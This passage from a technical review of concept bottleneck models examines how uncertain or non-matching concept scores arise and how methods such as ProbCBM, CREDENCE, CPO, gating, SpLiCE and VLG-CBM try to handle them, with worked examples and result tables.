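To get more detailed answers, Collins and colleagues recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered all 28 questions about two CUB photographs, which gave 4,984 answers. For each question, participants picked the options they considered plausible and dragged a bar to show how probable each was. About half of the photographs were ones that CBMs and CEMs had repeatedly misclassified, so the answers overrepresent difficult birds.

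The researchers then checked whether participants were well calibrated, which would mean, for example, that about 70% of the options they rated 70% likely were correct. Most did reasonably well, but their results were improved by the many options that were easy to rate at 0, such as the colour purple. People tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and 0 and 100 were the most common values. Collins and colleagues suggest that participants saved effort by leaving out unlikely options and rounding likely ones up to certainty. The names of the options also affected the answers, as few people chose "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even where it was appropriate.

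The "correct" answers in this check were averages over all of CUB's photographs of the species. A person who accurately described an unusual member of the species could be counted as wrong, so the check probably somewhat understates people's accuracy.

### Uncertain corrections

A person who corrects a CBM can enter a probability instead of a yes or no. Collins and colleagues simulated such corrections on chest x-rays and handwritten digits before using real answers. Models trained only on definite labels gained much less from uncertain corrections than from certain ones. Training on uncertain labels restored part of the benefit, but too much uncertainty made the models worse.

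On CUB, the researchers had to decide which number to use for "probably", and the choice sometimes changed CEM's accuracy dramatically. The cardinal photographed in deep shade, whose "black wing" score was 0.8, shows how this can happen. A person who cannot judge the colour in the shade might reasonably enter either 0.5 or 0.6. Entering 0.5 gives class scores of 2.35 for the cardinal and 2.2 for the scarlet tanager, so the model predicts a cardinal. Entering 0.6 gives 2.2 and 2.4, so it predicts a tanager.

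Corrections worked much better when they used the average answer for the species instead of the answer for the individual photograph. But species averages, like class-level labels, also help to identify the species, so this result doesn't show that the average describes the photograph better.

The 89 participants' answers were even harder for the models to use. Their corrections fixed some wrong predictions but also made some correct predictions wrong. This happened even when the researchers chose each question knowing which answer would help most. Training on CUB's own certainty ratings only partly reduced the problem.

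### What a score of 0.5 can mean

In an invented example, a CBM gives "orange beak" a score of 0.5 on each of four photographs. The table lists what ten people might answer if they could choose freely, and what five separately trained concept detectors might output.

| Photograph | Ten people | Five detectors | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beak's colour is between orange and red | Five say yes, five say no | All near 0.5 | A definition of "orange" |
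| The beak is half orange and half black | All say "partly" | All near 0.5 | Separate concepts for the base and the tip |
| A leaf covers the beak | All say "cannot see" | All near 0.5 | Another photograph |
| The beak is plainly orange, but the angle is unusual | All say yes | From 0.05 to 0.95 | More training photographs |

Ordinary training can produce all four scores. Suppose a network cannot tell a group of photographs apart, and a share q of them have the label "yes". If it gives them all the score p, its average loss is

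−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q. When half the labels are "yes", the best score is 0.5, whatever the reason for the split. CUB has only one annotator per photograph, so its labels cannot show whether a second person would have disagreed.

Training several detectors identifies only the last case in the table, and averaging their probabilities can hide even that case. For the groove-billed ani described earlier, the five "grey leg" probabilities average 0.52, although four of them are close to 0 or 1.

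Human labels can distinguish the other cases only if the labeling form lets people record the difference. If people must answer yes or no about a hidden beak, they have to guess, and their guesses may be split in the same way as opinions on whether a beak is orange or red. Setting a slider to 50% is also ambiguous, because it could mean that there is an even chance the beak is orange or that the beak is half orange.

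The "uncertain" labels in the chest x-ray dataset are also ambiguous. Collins and colleagues entered them as 0.5, but they note that such a label may reflect either the reader's doubt or an error in extracting the labels from the written reports.

### A distribution for each concept

One response is to predict a range of possible scores. In 2023, Kim and colleagues proposed the probabilistic concept bottleneck model (ProbCBM), which represents each concept by a normal distribution. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives the equations for a simple version. From the photograph, the network computes a mean μ and a variance σ² for each concept. The model then draws a logit η and converts it to a probability c:

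η ~ N(μ, σ²), c = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

The label head receives c, so different draws can lead to different classes. A user can repeat the draw to see how much the doubt about a concept affects the prediction.

Suppose two concepts both have a mean logit of 0, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Both have an average probability of 0.5, but a reader who sees the spread can tell them apart. About 95% of the draws for the first concept fall between 0.45 and 0.55, while about 46% of those for the second fall below 0.1 or above 0.9.

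ProbCBM itself applies this idea to vectors. Raman and colleagues describe it as giving each concept a normally distributed embedding, with the size of the distribution measuring the uncertainty. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues compared a jointly trained ProbCBM with a standard CBM in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025). On CUB, ProbCBM was slightly better in both species accuracy (76.6% against 75.3%) and concept AUC (0.943 against 0.937). On AwA2, the mammal dataset, it was less accurate (86.0% against 90.0%), so predicting distributions does not reliably improve accuracy.

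The spread has no labels of its own, and CUB's yes-or-no labels do not show why a concept is in doubt. A large variance could therefore reflect a vague word, a hidden part or too few examples. The spread also does not reliably track how visible a part is. In one photograph shown by Penaloza and colleagues, ProbCBM gave "white underparts" a score of 1.00 and an uncertainty of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zooming in on the bird made the underparts easier to see but raised the uncertainty to 0.76. Raman and colleagues also found that variants such as ProbCBM can reduce the influence of irrelevant image regions but do not eliminate it.

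### Separating model error from ambiguity

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, describe CREDENCE, a model with separate outputs for two kinds of doubt. It classifies text, but the same design could be used for images. Its input is a text, such as a restaurant review, and it works as follows:

1. A language network converts the text to features.
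2. Five small networks, called heads, each compute a probability for every concept, such as "good service".
3. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities form an interval. Their variance measures epistemic uncertainty.
4. A separate output estimates how ambiguous the text is. It learns from cases where annotators disagreed or answered "unknown".
5. A linear label head predicts the class from the average of the five probabilities.

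The interval also gives a range for each class score. If "black wing" had an interval from 0.3 to 0.8 in the cardinal photograph, the cardinal's class score would lie between 1.9 and 2.65, and the tanager's between 1.8 and 2.8. Either bird could have the higher score, so the prediction depends on a concept that the heads score differently.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested CREDENCE on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise). The ambiguity output had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown". The best competing method reached 0.356, and a ProbCBM reached 0.341. The variance among the heads correlated moderately with errors, at about 0.3. CREDENCE was about as accurate as the other CBMs.

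CREDENCE has an advantage in this comparison because only its ambiguity output was trained on the "unknown" answers. Without this output, its correlation also fell to 0.356. A version trained without any annotator labels reached 0.523. It therefore seems hard to infer what people find ambiguous from differences between heads alone, and a model needs training data about it.

An "unknown" answer also differs from disagreement, because the annotators may all agree that the information is missing, as they would for a beak behind a leaf. For noise, 75% of the answers were "unknown", probably because most reviews do not mention it. Disagreement may be harder to predict. On datasets about emotions and toxic comments, where people often judge the same text differently, the best correlations were 0.20 and 0.46. CREDENCE's outputs could therefore separate the unusual camera angle from the other three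 causes of a 0.5, but would not distinguish those three from one another.

The two kinds of uncertainty were related differently to accuracy. The model classified 85.7% of the reviews correctly when the ambiguity was high and the heads agreed, so a concept can be unclear without making the class hard to predict. Accuracy was only 56.6% when the ambiguity was low and the heads disagreed.

In a less convincing test, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the predicted values of the five most uncertain concepts with the true values. On CEBaB, accuracy rose by 18.7 points when they picked the concepts by ambiguity and by 6.4 points when they picked them by variance. But CEBaB has only four concepts, so both rules should have corrected all of them and produced the same gain.

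For images, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, attach an error range to concept scores derived from CLIP. Their method explains an existing classifier. Its inputs are a photograph's CLIP score for a concept, written cos θ, and a measure cos α of how well the classifier's features can reproduce that concept's CLIP scores across the dataset. The output is a range with centre m and half-width s:

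m = cos θ cos α, s = sin θ sin α

With a CLIP score of 0.24 and a good fit of cos α = 0.95, the range is 0.23 ± 0.30. The 0.30 on each side is ten times the gap of 0.03 between images with and without the concept in the earlier invented example. Such ranges are useful for reducing the weights of unreliable concepts, as Piratla and colleagues do, but less useful for individual photographs. α is the same for every photograph, and sin θ barely changes over the usual CLIP scores, so a photograph with a visible tail and one with a hidden tail get almost the same range.

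### Training on labels that may be wrong

The models above are designed to report doubt. Penaloza and colleagues instead try to limit the damage from wrong labels with a training method called concept preference optimisation (CPO). They point out that even a correct label can become wrong during training, because the standard procedure crops photographs at random and may cut off the part the label describes.

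CPO uses photographs with ordinary concept labels and produces ordinary concept scores. In each training step, the model samples a yes or no for every concept according to its current probabilities. A concept causes no update if the sample matches the recorded label; otherwise, training treats the recorded label as better and raises its probability.

Let p be the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Ordinary training changes the logit in proportion to 1 − p. CPO makes the same change only when the label it draws differs from the recorded one. This happens with probability 1 − p, so the average change is proportional to (1 − p)². At p = 0.5, this halves the change from 0.5 to 0.25.

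Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels shift CPO's updates less than they shift those of ordinary training. However, CPO also shrinks the updates from correct labels, often by a larger proportion. The update falls from 0.1 to 0.01 when the model gives a correct label a probability of 0.9, but only from 0.9 to 0.81 when it gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1. The proof therefore does not fully explain why CPO works better in the experiments.

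In one experiment on CUB, the researchers flipped a larger share of the labels where annotators had been less certain. They flipped 10% of the labels rated "definitely", 20% of those rated "probably", and 30% and 40% of those with the next two ratings down. The table compares the results with those for unaltered labels.

| Model and training | Species accuracy, unaltered | Species accuracy, flipped | Concept AUC, unaltered | Concept AUC, flipped |
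|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, ordinary | 75.3% | 73.3% | 0.937 | 0.876 |
| CBM, CPO | 80.0% | 79.3% | 0.952 | 0.913 |
| CEM, ordinary | 80.0% | 70.4% | 0.946 | 0.831 |
| CEM, CPO | 80.7% | 75.7% | 0.931 | 0.846 |

CPO helps most with species accuracy, and a standard CBM trained with it loses less than a point when the labels become noisy. The concept AUC is harder to interpret because the labels are class-level, so a model can also raise it by recognizing the species and looking up that species' concepts.

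CPO also stops a score from estimating the share of annotators who would say "yes". Suppose 80% of the labels in a group of indistinguishable photographs are "yes". Ordinary training settles at a score of 0.8. CPO's average updates balance when 0.8(1 − p)² = 0.2p², where p is the score for "yes", so it settles at 0.67.

For the "white underparts" photograph, the CPO model gave a score of 0.71, which rose to 0.84 after zooming in and fell to 0.53 when a block covered the bird. The standard CBM gave 1.00, 1.00 and 0.01. CPO's score for the covered photograph is sensible, since that photograph contains no evidence either way. But the uncertainty that Penaloza and colleagues report for CPO is 4p(1 − p), where p is the score, so it is always highest at 0.5 and adds no information about the cause of the uncertainty.

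### A guarantee for automatic labels

When a language model suggests the concepts and a detector finds them in photographs, annotators' certainty is not available. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the detector's confidence instead. The inputs are photographs with class labels, and the output is a set of concept labels for each photograph:

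1. GPT-3, a language model, lists candidate concepts for each class.
2. An object detector searches each photograph for the candidates of its class and gives each one it finds a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The method keeps the concepts whose confidence exceeds a cut-off, and a CBM trains on these labels.

To choose the cut-off, Li and Huai set aside 20% of the training photographs and compute three losses on them. Discriminability compares the photograph's similarity to the kept concepts with its similarity to those of other classes. Coverage measures whether the kept concepts represent the full list for the class, and diversity measures whether they differ from one another. For each loss, the user sets a limit α. The method picks the highest cut-off at which the average loss on the N photographs set aside is at most α − (1 − α)/N. With a limit of 0.2 and 1,000 photographs, the average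 must be at most 0.1992. This margin guarantees that the expected loss on a new photograph from the same source is at most 0.2.

The guarantee covers the three losses but not the share of wrong labels, and none of the losses uses a person's judgement of whether the concept is visible. All three fall as the method keeps more concepts, so a stricter limit on them can lower the cut-off and admit more doubtful detections. Keeping every candidate, including the false ones, would make the coverage and diversity losses zero.

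The reported discriminability losses are also hard to reconcile with the published formula. It divides the summed similarities of the kept concepts by those of all concepts from other classes, then subtracts the result from 1. Each similarity is 1 plus a CLIP score. With equally long concept lists and typical CLIP scores, the loss can hardly fall below 0.86 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but Li and Huai report 0.68. On CUB, which has 200 species, the loss would stay near 0.99, but they report meeting a limit of 0.7.

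The practical results do not depend on this formula. The new method's species accuracy on CUB was 75.5%, compared with 74.4% for VLG-CBM and 63.4% for LaBo. Its accuracy on the worst species was 25%, compared with 20% for VLG-CBM and 16.7% for LaBo. The gain over VLG-CBM on the worst species came from a step that pastes patches showing rare concepts into other training photographs. Without this step, the new method also scored 20%.

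### Declining to give concepts

A model can also withhold its concepts when they are doubtful. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022) proposes a "Sidecar" CBM whose network predicts both the concepts and the class from the image. If the highest concept probability exceeds 0.75, the label head predicts the class from the concepts, as in a standard CBM. Otherwise, the model outputs the network's direct class prediction and gives no concepts.

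In one test, the model classified CIFAR-10 photographs by whether they show something alive, using the ten original classes, such as "bird" and "truck", as concepts. Lockhart and colleagues removed some of the concept labels from the training data to make the concepts harder to learn. Concept F1 in the table covers only the photographs for which the Sidecar model gave concepts.

| Labels removed | Accuracy, standard CBM | Accuracy, Sidecar | Photographs with concepts | Concept F1, Sidecar |
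|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 96.4% | 65.3% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 84.3% | 95.6% | 11.0% | 0.97 |
| 75% | 50.4% | 95.5% | 0.5% | 0.95 |

With all the labels, the standard CBM's concept F1 was 0.73, so abstaining made the remaining explanations much more reliable. With 75% of the labels missing, the Sidecar model kept its accuracy by giving up almost all its explanations. It then worked like an ordinary classifier, which reached 95.4% on the same task.

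The low scores here may also come from missing labels. If training treated these as "absent", clearly visible trucks would have the label "truck" in only 25% of cases, and the best score for them would be about 0.25.

The rule suits tasks where exactly one concept is true. A CUB model outputs 112 scores, and one obvious feature, such as a black wing, would be enough to pass the 0.75 threshold. The model would then output its uncertain predictions about a hidden tail along with the rest.

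*ReCBM* (2026) uses each concept's uncertainty to decide whether that concept may influence others and whether the model should correct it using related concepts. This could help when a blurred wing has the same colour as a clearly visible back. But if the tail is out of frame, the model can only use the rest of the bird to infer what tail such birds usually have, so it may again give a high score to a concept that is not visible in the image.

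## What non-matching scores do to explanations, and how they are suppressed

An explanation of a CBM's prediction usually lists the concepts with the largest contributions. Concepts that are absent from the input but have sizeable scores can appear in this list, or change the prediction without appearing in it.

### An offset that looks like evidence

Suppose every concept score rises by the same amount a. The score of class k becomes

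bₖ + wₖ₁(c₁ + a) + wₖ₂(c₂ + a) + … = fₖ(c) + a(wₖ₁ + wₖ₂ + …)

so it rises by a times the sum of the class's weights. If one class's weights sum to 40 and another's to 10, raising every score by 0.2 adds 8 points to one class and 2 to the other. Training can cancel this by lowering the two constants by 8 and 2, which restores every prediction. But each contribution has still changed by a·wₖⱼ, and a list of concepts doesn't show the constant that cancels the change.

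The hallucination test of Kazmierczak and colleagues gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Suppose "tail" has the test's average ImageNet scores (0.194 when visible, 0.192 when out of view and 0.148 for an unrelated class) and a weight of 30 for "tiger cat". For a cat with a visible tail, the explanation then shows a contribution of 5.81 next to the word "tail". About 4.45 of this would also appear for an unrelated class such as a gondola, 1.31 comes from the image showing a cat, and only 0.05 comes from the tail being visible.

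More generally, we can pick any reference score rⱼ for a concept and split its contribution in two:

wₖⱼcⱼ = wₖⱼ(cⱼ − rⱼ) + wₖⱼrⱼ

The last term is the same for every image, so we can move it into the constant. The choice of reference doesn't change the classifier, but it does change the listed contributions and can even reverse their signs. A contribution is therefore only meaningful relative to a reference score. Standardising the scores uses the dataset average as the reference.

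### Many small contributions

Large vocabularies cause a different problem. In an invented example, a model with 405 concepts chooses between two birds, and five of the concepts are visible.

| | Northern cardinal | Scarlet tanager |
|---|---|---|
| Five visible concepts | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 | 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 |
| 400 absent concepts | 400 × 0.010 = 4.0 | 400 × 0.015 = 6.0 |
| **Class score** | **8.5** | **10.0** |

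The visible concepts favor the cardinal, but the model predicts a tanager. Each absent concept contributes less than 2% as much as a visible one, so a list of the top five would show only visible concepts and leave out 60% of the tanager's score.

Small contributions add up to less if their signs vary. If each of the 400 contributions were independently 0.015 or −0.015, their sum would typically be only about 0.3 or −0.3. But CLIP scores are not independent, because part of each score depends only on the image and raises or lowers the scores of all the concepts together.

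*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) compares explanations from several CBMs and finds that concepts outside the top five account for a significant part of the total in two earlier models, including Label-free CBM.

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, report the scores for a photograph of an electric ray that their model mistook for a stingray. The five largest contributions add up to 2.15 for "electric ray" and 1.94 for "stingray", so the listed concepts favor the correct answer. But the class scores are 1.65 and 1.97. The unlisted terms, including the constants, lowered the electric ray's score by half a point and decided the prediction.

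### Explanations by absence

Srivastava and colleagues observe that Label-free CBM's explanations often rely on negative concepts, such as "NOT a rosy breast" for a woodpecker, and consider such explanations less informative.

A simple count supports them. If 10 of 200 species have a rosy breast, seeing it rules out 190 species, while its absence rules out only 10. Absence can still distinguish two similar classes. For example, the lack of black wings is a good reason to choose a cardinal over a scarlet tanager.

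Bhalla and colleagues object that the negative of a concept often has no clear meaning. For example, "tiger" has no opposite, unlike "day", whose opposite is "night". They also find that antonyms are not negatives of each other in CLIP's embedding space.

Forbidding negative weights removes these contributions from the explanation, but it need not change the model's predictions, because adding the same number to a concept's weight for every class changes all the class scores equally. In the cardinal example at the start, "red breast" had weights of 2, 2 and −2 for the cardinal, the tanager and the crow. Adding 2 gives 4, 4 and 0. A red breast still favors the cardinal and the tanager over the crow by the same margin, but no explanation would now list it as evidence against a crow. The same method can remove the negative weights from any linear label head.

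### Correcting one of several correlated scores

Suppose a model mistakes a dog for a cat. The correlated CLIP concepts "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" each score 0.8 and have a weight of 1 for "cat", so together they add 2.4 to the "cat" score. If a person notices that the tail is out of frame and sets its score to 0, the other two concepts still add 1.6. If the "dog" score is 1.5, the model still predicts "cat".

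When several concepts carry the same information, training often spreads the weight over them, because many label heads use a penalty that includes the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 3 for three weights of 1, but 9 for a single weight of 3. With ten such concepts, correcting one removes only about a tenth of their joint contribution.

Correlated concepts can also have weights of opposite sign. In the electric ray photograph, "blue dotted ray skin" added 1.67 to the stingray's score, while "dotted ray skin" subtracted 0.93. These descriptions are nearly the same, so neither contribution means much without the other. A person who corrected only one of the two concept scores could change the class score a lot.

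### Fewer weights for each class

The most common remedy is to make most weights in the label head exactly zero. Srivastava and colleagues, like the developers of Label-free CBM, train the head with an elastic-net penalty. Training minimises the class error plus λ times

(1 − α) · ½ · (sum of squared weights) + α · (sum of absolute weights)

The absolute values push small weights to zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. This shortens the explanation for each class.

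Making the final layer's weights sparse doesn't much reduce the number of concepts that affect the choice among all classes, because a concept drops out only if its weight is zero for every class. If each of 1,000 classes used 30 concepts picked at random from 4,500, only about six concepts would be unused. Schrodi and colleagues found that Label-free CBM used an average of 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts (94%) per ImageNet photograph, and nearly all 212 on CUB.

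These counts overstate the problem for someone who only wants to know what raised one class's score, but they matter more to someone who asks why the model rejected all the others. Sparse weights also made Schrodi and colleagues' own model rely too heavily on single concepts. To counter this, the team randomly switched off some concepts during training.

### A gate for each image and concept

Another approach is to decide separately for each image which concepts may count. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) does this by adding a yes-or-no gate to each CLIP score. A small learned layer takes the image embedding and outputs the probability that each concept is relevant. In training, the model samples each gate from its probability, and a penalty pulls the probabilities towards a preset value. At test time, a concept counts if its probability exceeds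 5%, and otherwise its contribution is exactly zero.

The model applies these gates at two levels:

1. At the high level, the concepts are the class names, and the model compares them with the whole image.
2. Each class name that passes its gate unlocks a list of attributes, such as wing colours.
3. At the low level, the model cuts the image into 16 patches and compares each patch with the unlocked attributes, which have gates of their own.
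4. Each patch gives a score for every class, and the model keeps the highest score for each class.

On CUB, linking the levels raised the low level's species accuracy from 59.6% to 73.2%; the high level reached 79.5%. Linking also reduced the share of active attributes from 58% to 29.8%.

Panousis and colleagues use the Jaccard index to check whether the gates choose the right attributes. The index is the number of attributes that both the model and the annotator marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. For individual CUB photographs, it was 17.6%, compared with 9.5% for an earlier gated model that uses only the whole image. For a bird with 30 of the 312 attributes, opening 30% of the gates at random would give about 8%.

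The gates' ordinary accuracy, which also counts correct "no" answers, was much higher at 81%, but answering "no" to every attribute would be right about 90% of the time for such a bird.

The design also makes it easy for the model to identify the species and select that species' attributes instead of checking which ones appear in the photograph. The high-level concepts are class names, and on CUB the attributes they unlock come from a summary of the annotations for each class. The gates matched the species' attributes better (32.5%) than those of the individual photograph, although the models without this link between class names and attributes show a similar gap. The gates learn only from the class labels, so training rewards opening a gate when the concept helps the prediction, whether or not it is visible.

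### Subtracting a learned offset

The model of Schrodi and colleagues, UCBM, has a gate that deals directly with the offset problem. Instead of starting from a list of words, it finds directions that recur in a trained network's activations. A concept's score is the normalised cosine similarity between an image's activations and one of these directions. The gate then computes

max(0, cⱼ − oⱼ)

where oⱼ is an offset learned for each concept. For example, if images without a concept typically score 0.21, images with it score 0.24 and the offset is 0.225, the gate turns the typical scores into 0 and 0.015. A penalty on the gate's outputs encourages zeros.

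| Dataset | Concepts used per image | Accuracy, UCBM | Accuracy, no selection | Accuracy, original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21 of 3,000 (0.7%) | 79.0% | 79.6% | 80.9% |
| CUB | 81 of 200 (40%) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 76.7% |
| Places-365 | 51 of 1,825 (2.8%) | 50.9% | 51.9% | 53.7% |

The selection lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The 0.7% figure applies only to ImageNet, and 81 concepts for a bird are still too many to read.

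A larger drawback is that the concepts have no names, so a person has to look at the images that activate each concept most strongly and guess what they have in common. Schrodi and colleagues did this for only ten ImageNet classes, and one concept in the electric ray example is labeled only with a question mark.

The offset also doesn't make overlapping scores separable. In the earlier Gaussian example, most of the images above this same threshold lacked the concept.

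Schrodi and colleagues' formula for a contribution uses the score before the gate subtracts the offset, but the label head receives the score after the subtraction. The displayed contributions therefore need not add up to the class score, which may account for part of the half point missing in the electric ray example.

### Making concepts compete

CLIP scores each concept separately, so a photograph of a cat can have high scores for "cat", "kitten", "tail" and "whiskers" at once. SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, looks for a short list of concepts that together reproduce the image embedding. The vocabulary contains 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases from image captions. The method works as follows:

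1. Subtract the average image embedding from the image's embedding and the average concept embedding from each concept's, then rescale them to length 1. This removes most of the modality gap.
2. Find weights w, none of them negative, that minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(w₁ + w₂ + …). Here z is the image embedding and the columns of C are the concept embeddings.
3. Use the non-zero weights, typically 5 to 20 of them, as the concept scores.

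This suppresses redundant concepts. For example, suppose an image has a similarity of 0.40 with "cat" and 0.34 with "kitten", the two concepts have a similarity of 0.8 with each other, and λ is 0.2. If "cat" is the only concept used, its best weight is 0.40 − 0.2 = 0.2. The similarity left for "kitten" is 0.34 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.18. This is below λ, so "kitten" gets a weight of exactly zero.

A concept therefore gets a zero when adding it would not improve the match enough to outweigh the penalty, even if the concept is present. For example, a clearly visible tail can get a zero if "cat" already accounts for most of the embedding.

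When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the match with the original embedding improved slightly, but the concepts agreed less well with human captions. Many of the concepts with negative weights were not in the image.

Even the standard version reproduces the embedding poorly, often no better than a vocabulary of random vectors, but its classification accuracy stays much closer to CLIP's. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly non-semantic noise. This is plausible, but some of it may be meaningful detail that the vocabulary cannot express. Many ImageNet classes are animals that are hard to describe in one or two words, and adding the class names to the vocabulary improved accuracy considerably.

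Editing the scores can affect one task much more than another. Setting the scores for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in celebrity portraits lowered the accuracy of detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while the accuracy of predicting gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

### Training on an object detector's labels

VLG-CBM gets its concept labels much as the method of Li and Huai does. A detector, Grounding DINO, searches each training photo for the concepts that a language model listed for the photo's class and draws boxes around those it finds. Concepts with a box above a set confidence get the label "present", and all others get "absent". VLG-CBM drops concepts that the detector never finds, including many that are not visual, such as "loud music".

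A network then learns to predict these labels. To add variety, training also uses crops around single boxes, each labelled with only the concept in its box. The label head is sparse and receives standardised logits.

With about five concepts per class, VLG-CBM was at least 4.3 percentage points more accurate than earlier models on five datasets. Training on its labels also lowers the scores of absent concepts, which CLIP's training does not do.

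However, the detector searches only for concepts on the correct class's list. A concept that appears only on other classes' lists is labeled "absent" even when it is visible. If "citrus fruit" is listed under "orange" but not "lemon", every image of a lemon trains the network to give "citrus fruit" a low score. Non-matching scores then fall partly because the labels encode the class, so lower scores are weak evidence of better detection.

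*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the vision-language model GPT-4o to judge whether the concepts with the largest contributions were in the image. It also tested whether the most active region in a saliency map contained the right body part, and whether blanking out that part lowered the concept score. The paper's model, LCBM, learns a typical image feature for each concept and uses it to steer the concept score towards matching regions. The table shows the results on CUB.

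| Model | Top concepts judged present | Active region contains the part | Score remaining without the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 44.7% | 65.3% | 87.2% |
| LaBo | 72.8% | not tested | not tested |
| VLG-CBM | 68.2% | 53.8% | 90.4% |
| LCBM | 76.6% | 72.4% | 79.3% |

VLG-CBM's explanations contain far more visible concepts than Label-free CBM's, but its scores depend less on the correct part of the bird. The network can match VLG-CBM's yes-or-no labels without using the evidence inside the bounding box.

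Label-free CBM's 44.7% may make it look worse than it is. Many of its explanations cite the absence of a concept. If the count included these, a correct "NOT a rosy breast" would have been counted as an error because the breast was not rosy. GPT-4o also wrote the concepts for LCBM, so it may have recognised them more easily.

### Separating the object from its context

CHILI works on the CLIP score itself. A vision transformer's image embedding is mostly a sum of small contributions from attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the image. The embedding's similarity to a phrase is therefore also a sum, with one term for each layer, head and position, plus a remainder.

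Kazmierczak and colleagues first smooth each head's map of contributions, because transformers sometimes store information about the whole image at unrelated positions. They then compare the map with outlines of the concept in training images. The overlap, IoU, is the area that the highlighted region and the outline share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Each head gets the weight

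w = average of (1 − exp(−α · IoU))

where α is a setting that controls how quickly the weight grows. A share w of the head's contribution counts as "object" and the rest as "context". The CBM uses only the object part as its concept score.

Accuracy fell only slightly, by between 0.15 percentage points (on CUB) and 0.75 (on ImageNet). The method doesn't require retraining CLIP, but it does need outlines of concepts.

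It also detects concepts within a class only slightly better than the raw score does. One likely reason is that each head has the same weight for every photograph, while the object score adds up the heads' contributions from the whole picture. If a head that usually finds the right part responds to a cat's face when scoring "tail", that response stays in the score.

### Merging concepts that fire together

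CHOQOLATE accepts that CLIP cannot separate some concepts and combines them into a few groups, called nodes. Kazmierczak and colleagues feed the min-max-scaled scores to each node, which computes a Choquet integral, a kind of weighted average that also includes pairs of concepts. For two concepts with scores u₁ and u₂, it is

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b · min(u₁, u₂) + c · max(u₁, u₂)

The four weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts score highly, and the maximum is high if either does. A second layer of the same kind turns the node values into class scores. An explanation shows each node as a word cloud, where each concept's size reflects its own weight plus half the weight of each pair that includes it.

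Using eight nodes each, CHOQOLATE classified scenes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with 64.2% accuracy, and the best competing method reached 56.9%. CHOQOLATE's nodes also depended on far fewer concepts. For cats, dogs and cars, one node grouped "ear", "muzzle" and "torso", while another grouped "bodywork", "license plate" and "engine".

Eight nodes are too few for 200 bird species. The paper's main results give an accuracy of 34.2% on CUB, and an appendix gives 54.6% for a configuration described as the same. Both figures are below the 65.1% of the ordinary CLIP-based CBM in the CHILI experiments. The method also scales badly, since a node for 226 concepts needs 226² (about 51,000) weights.

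Merging makes it possible to remove a whole set of misleading concepts. In one test, most training photographs showed waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Deleting the background concepts from the trained model raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 46.5% to 68.3%, although results varied by about 10 points between runs.

All the weights are positive, so explanations cannot include the absence of a concept. As Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge, the lack of ears can still help the model predict a car by lowering the animals' scores. Merging doesn't reveal whether the tail is visible. The word cloud only makes it clearer that a high "tail" score mainly indicates an animal.

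### Do sparser models choose the right concepts?

Most of these remedies reduce the number of concepts that affect a prediction. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) tests whether the remaining concepts are correct. It uses image-level labels and gives every model the same vocabulary, CUB's 312 attributes. For each photograph, it measures sparsity (the share of concepts that are inactive) and precision (the share of active concepts that the annotator marked). The Clarity score is the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and class accuracy, so a low value for any one of them lowers the score.

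The comparison includes three types of per-image gate, and the table shows the type with the highest Clarity on CUB. It also includes Post-hoc CBM, which converts a trained network into a CBM, and Sparse-CBM, which is trained to activate few concepts per image (Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*).

| Model | Species accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
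|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, human labels | 61.7% | 93.6% | 65.3% | 0.63 |
| Gated, human labels | 77.5% | 96.6% | 53.8% | 0.72 |
| Gated, CLIP scores | 76.4% | 95.6% | 18.3% | 0.38 |
| Label-free CBM | 70.1% | 96.2% | 16.9% | 0.35 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 55.5% | 83.2% | 10.9% | 0.25 |
| Sparse-CBM | 34.2% | 83.8% | 10.0% | 0.21 |

The two gated models are almost equally sparse and accurate, but the one trained on human labels is about three times as precise. Label-free CBM activates about 12 concepts per photograph, of which only about two are marked. The two birds pictured in the study have 28 and 30 marked attributes, so choosing attributes at random would give a precision of 9% or 10%. Post-hoc CBM and Sparse-CBM are barely more precise than that.

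Sparsity helps somewhat. Within each method, raising the threshold for counting a concept as active generally increased precision. But the underlying CLIP scores detected CUB's attributes poorly, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57, and the gates learned only from the class labels.

The figures for some models depend on the setting. Panousis and Marcos note that several of these models were designed for much larger vocabularies. Semenov and colleagues reported 80% accuracy on CUB with their own vocabulary, so the 34.2% probably doesn't represent their method fairly. Label-free CBM has a sparsity of 96% here but used nearly every concept in Schrodi and colleagues' count, presumably because the two studies define an active concept differently.

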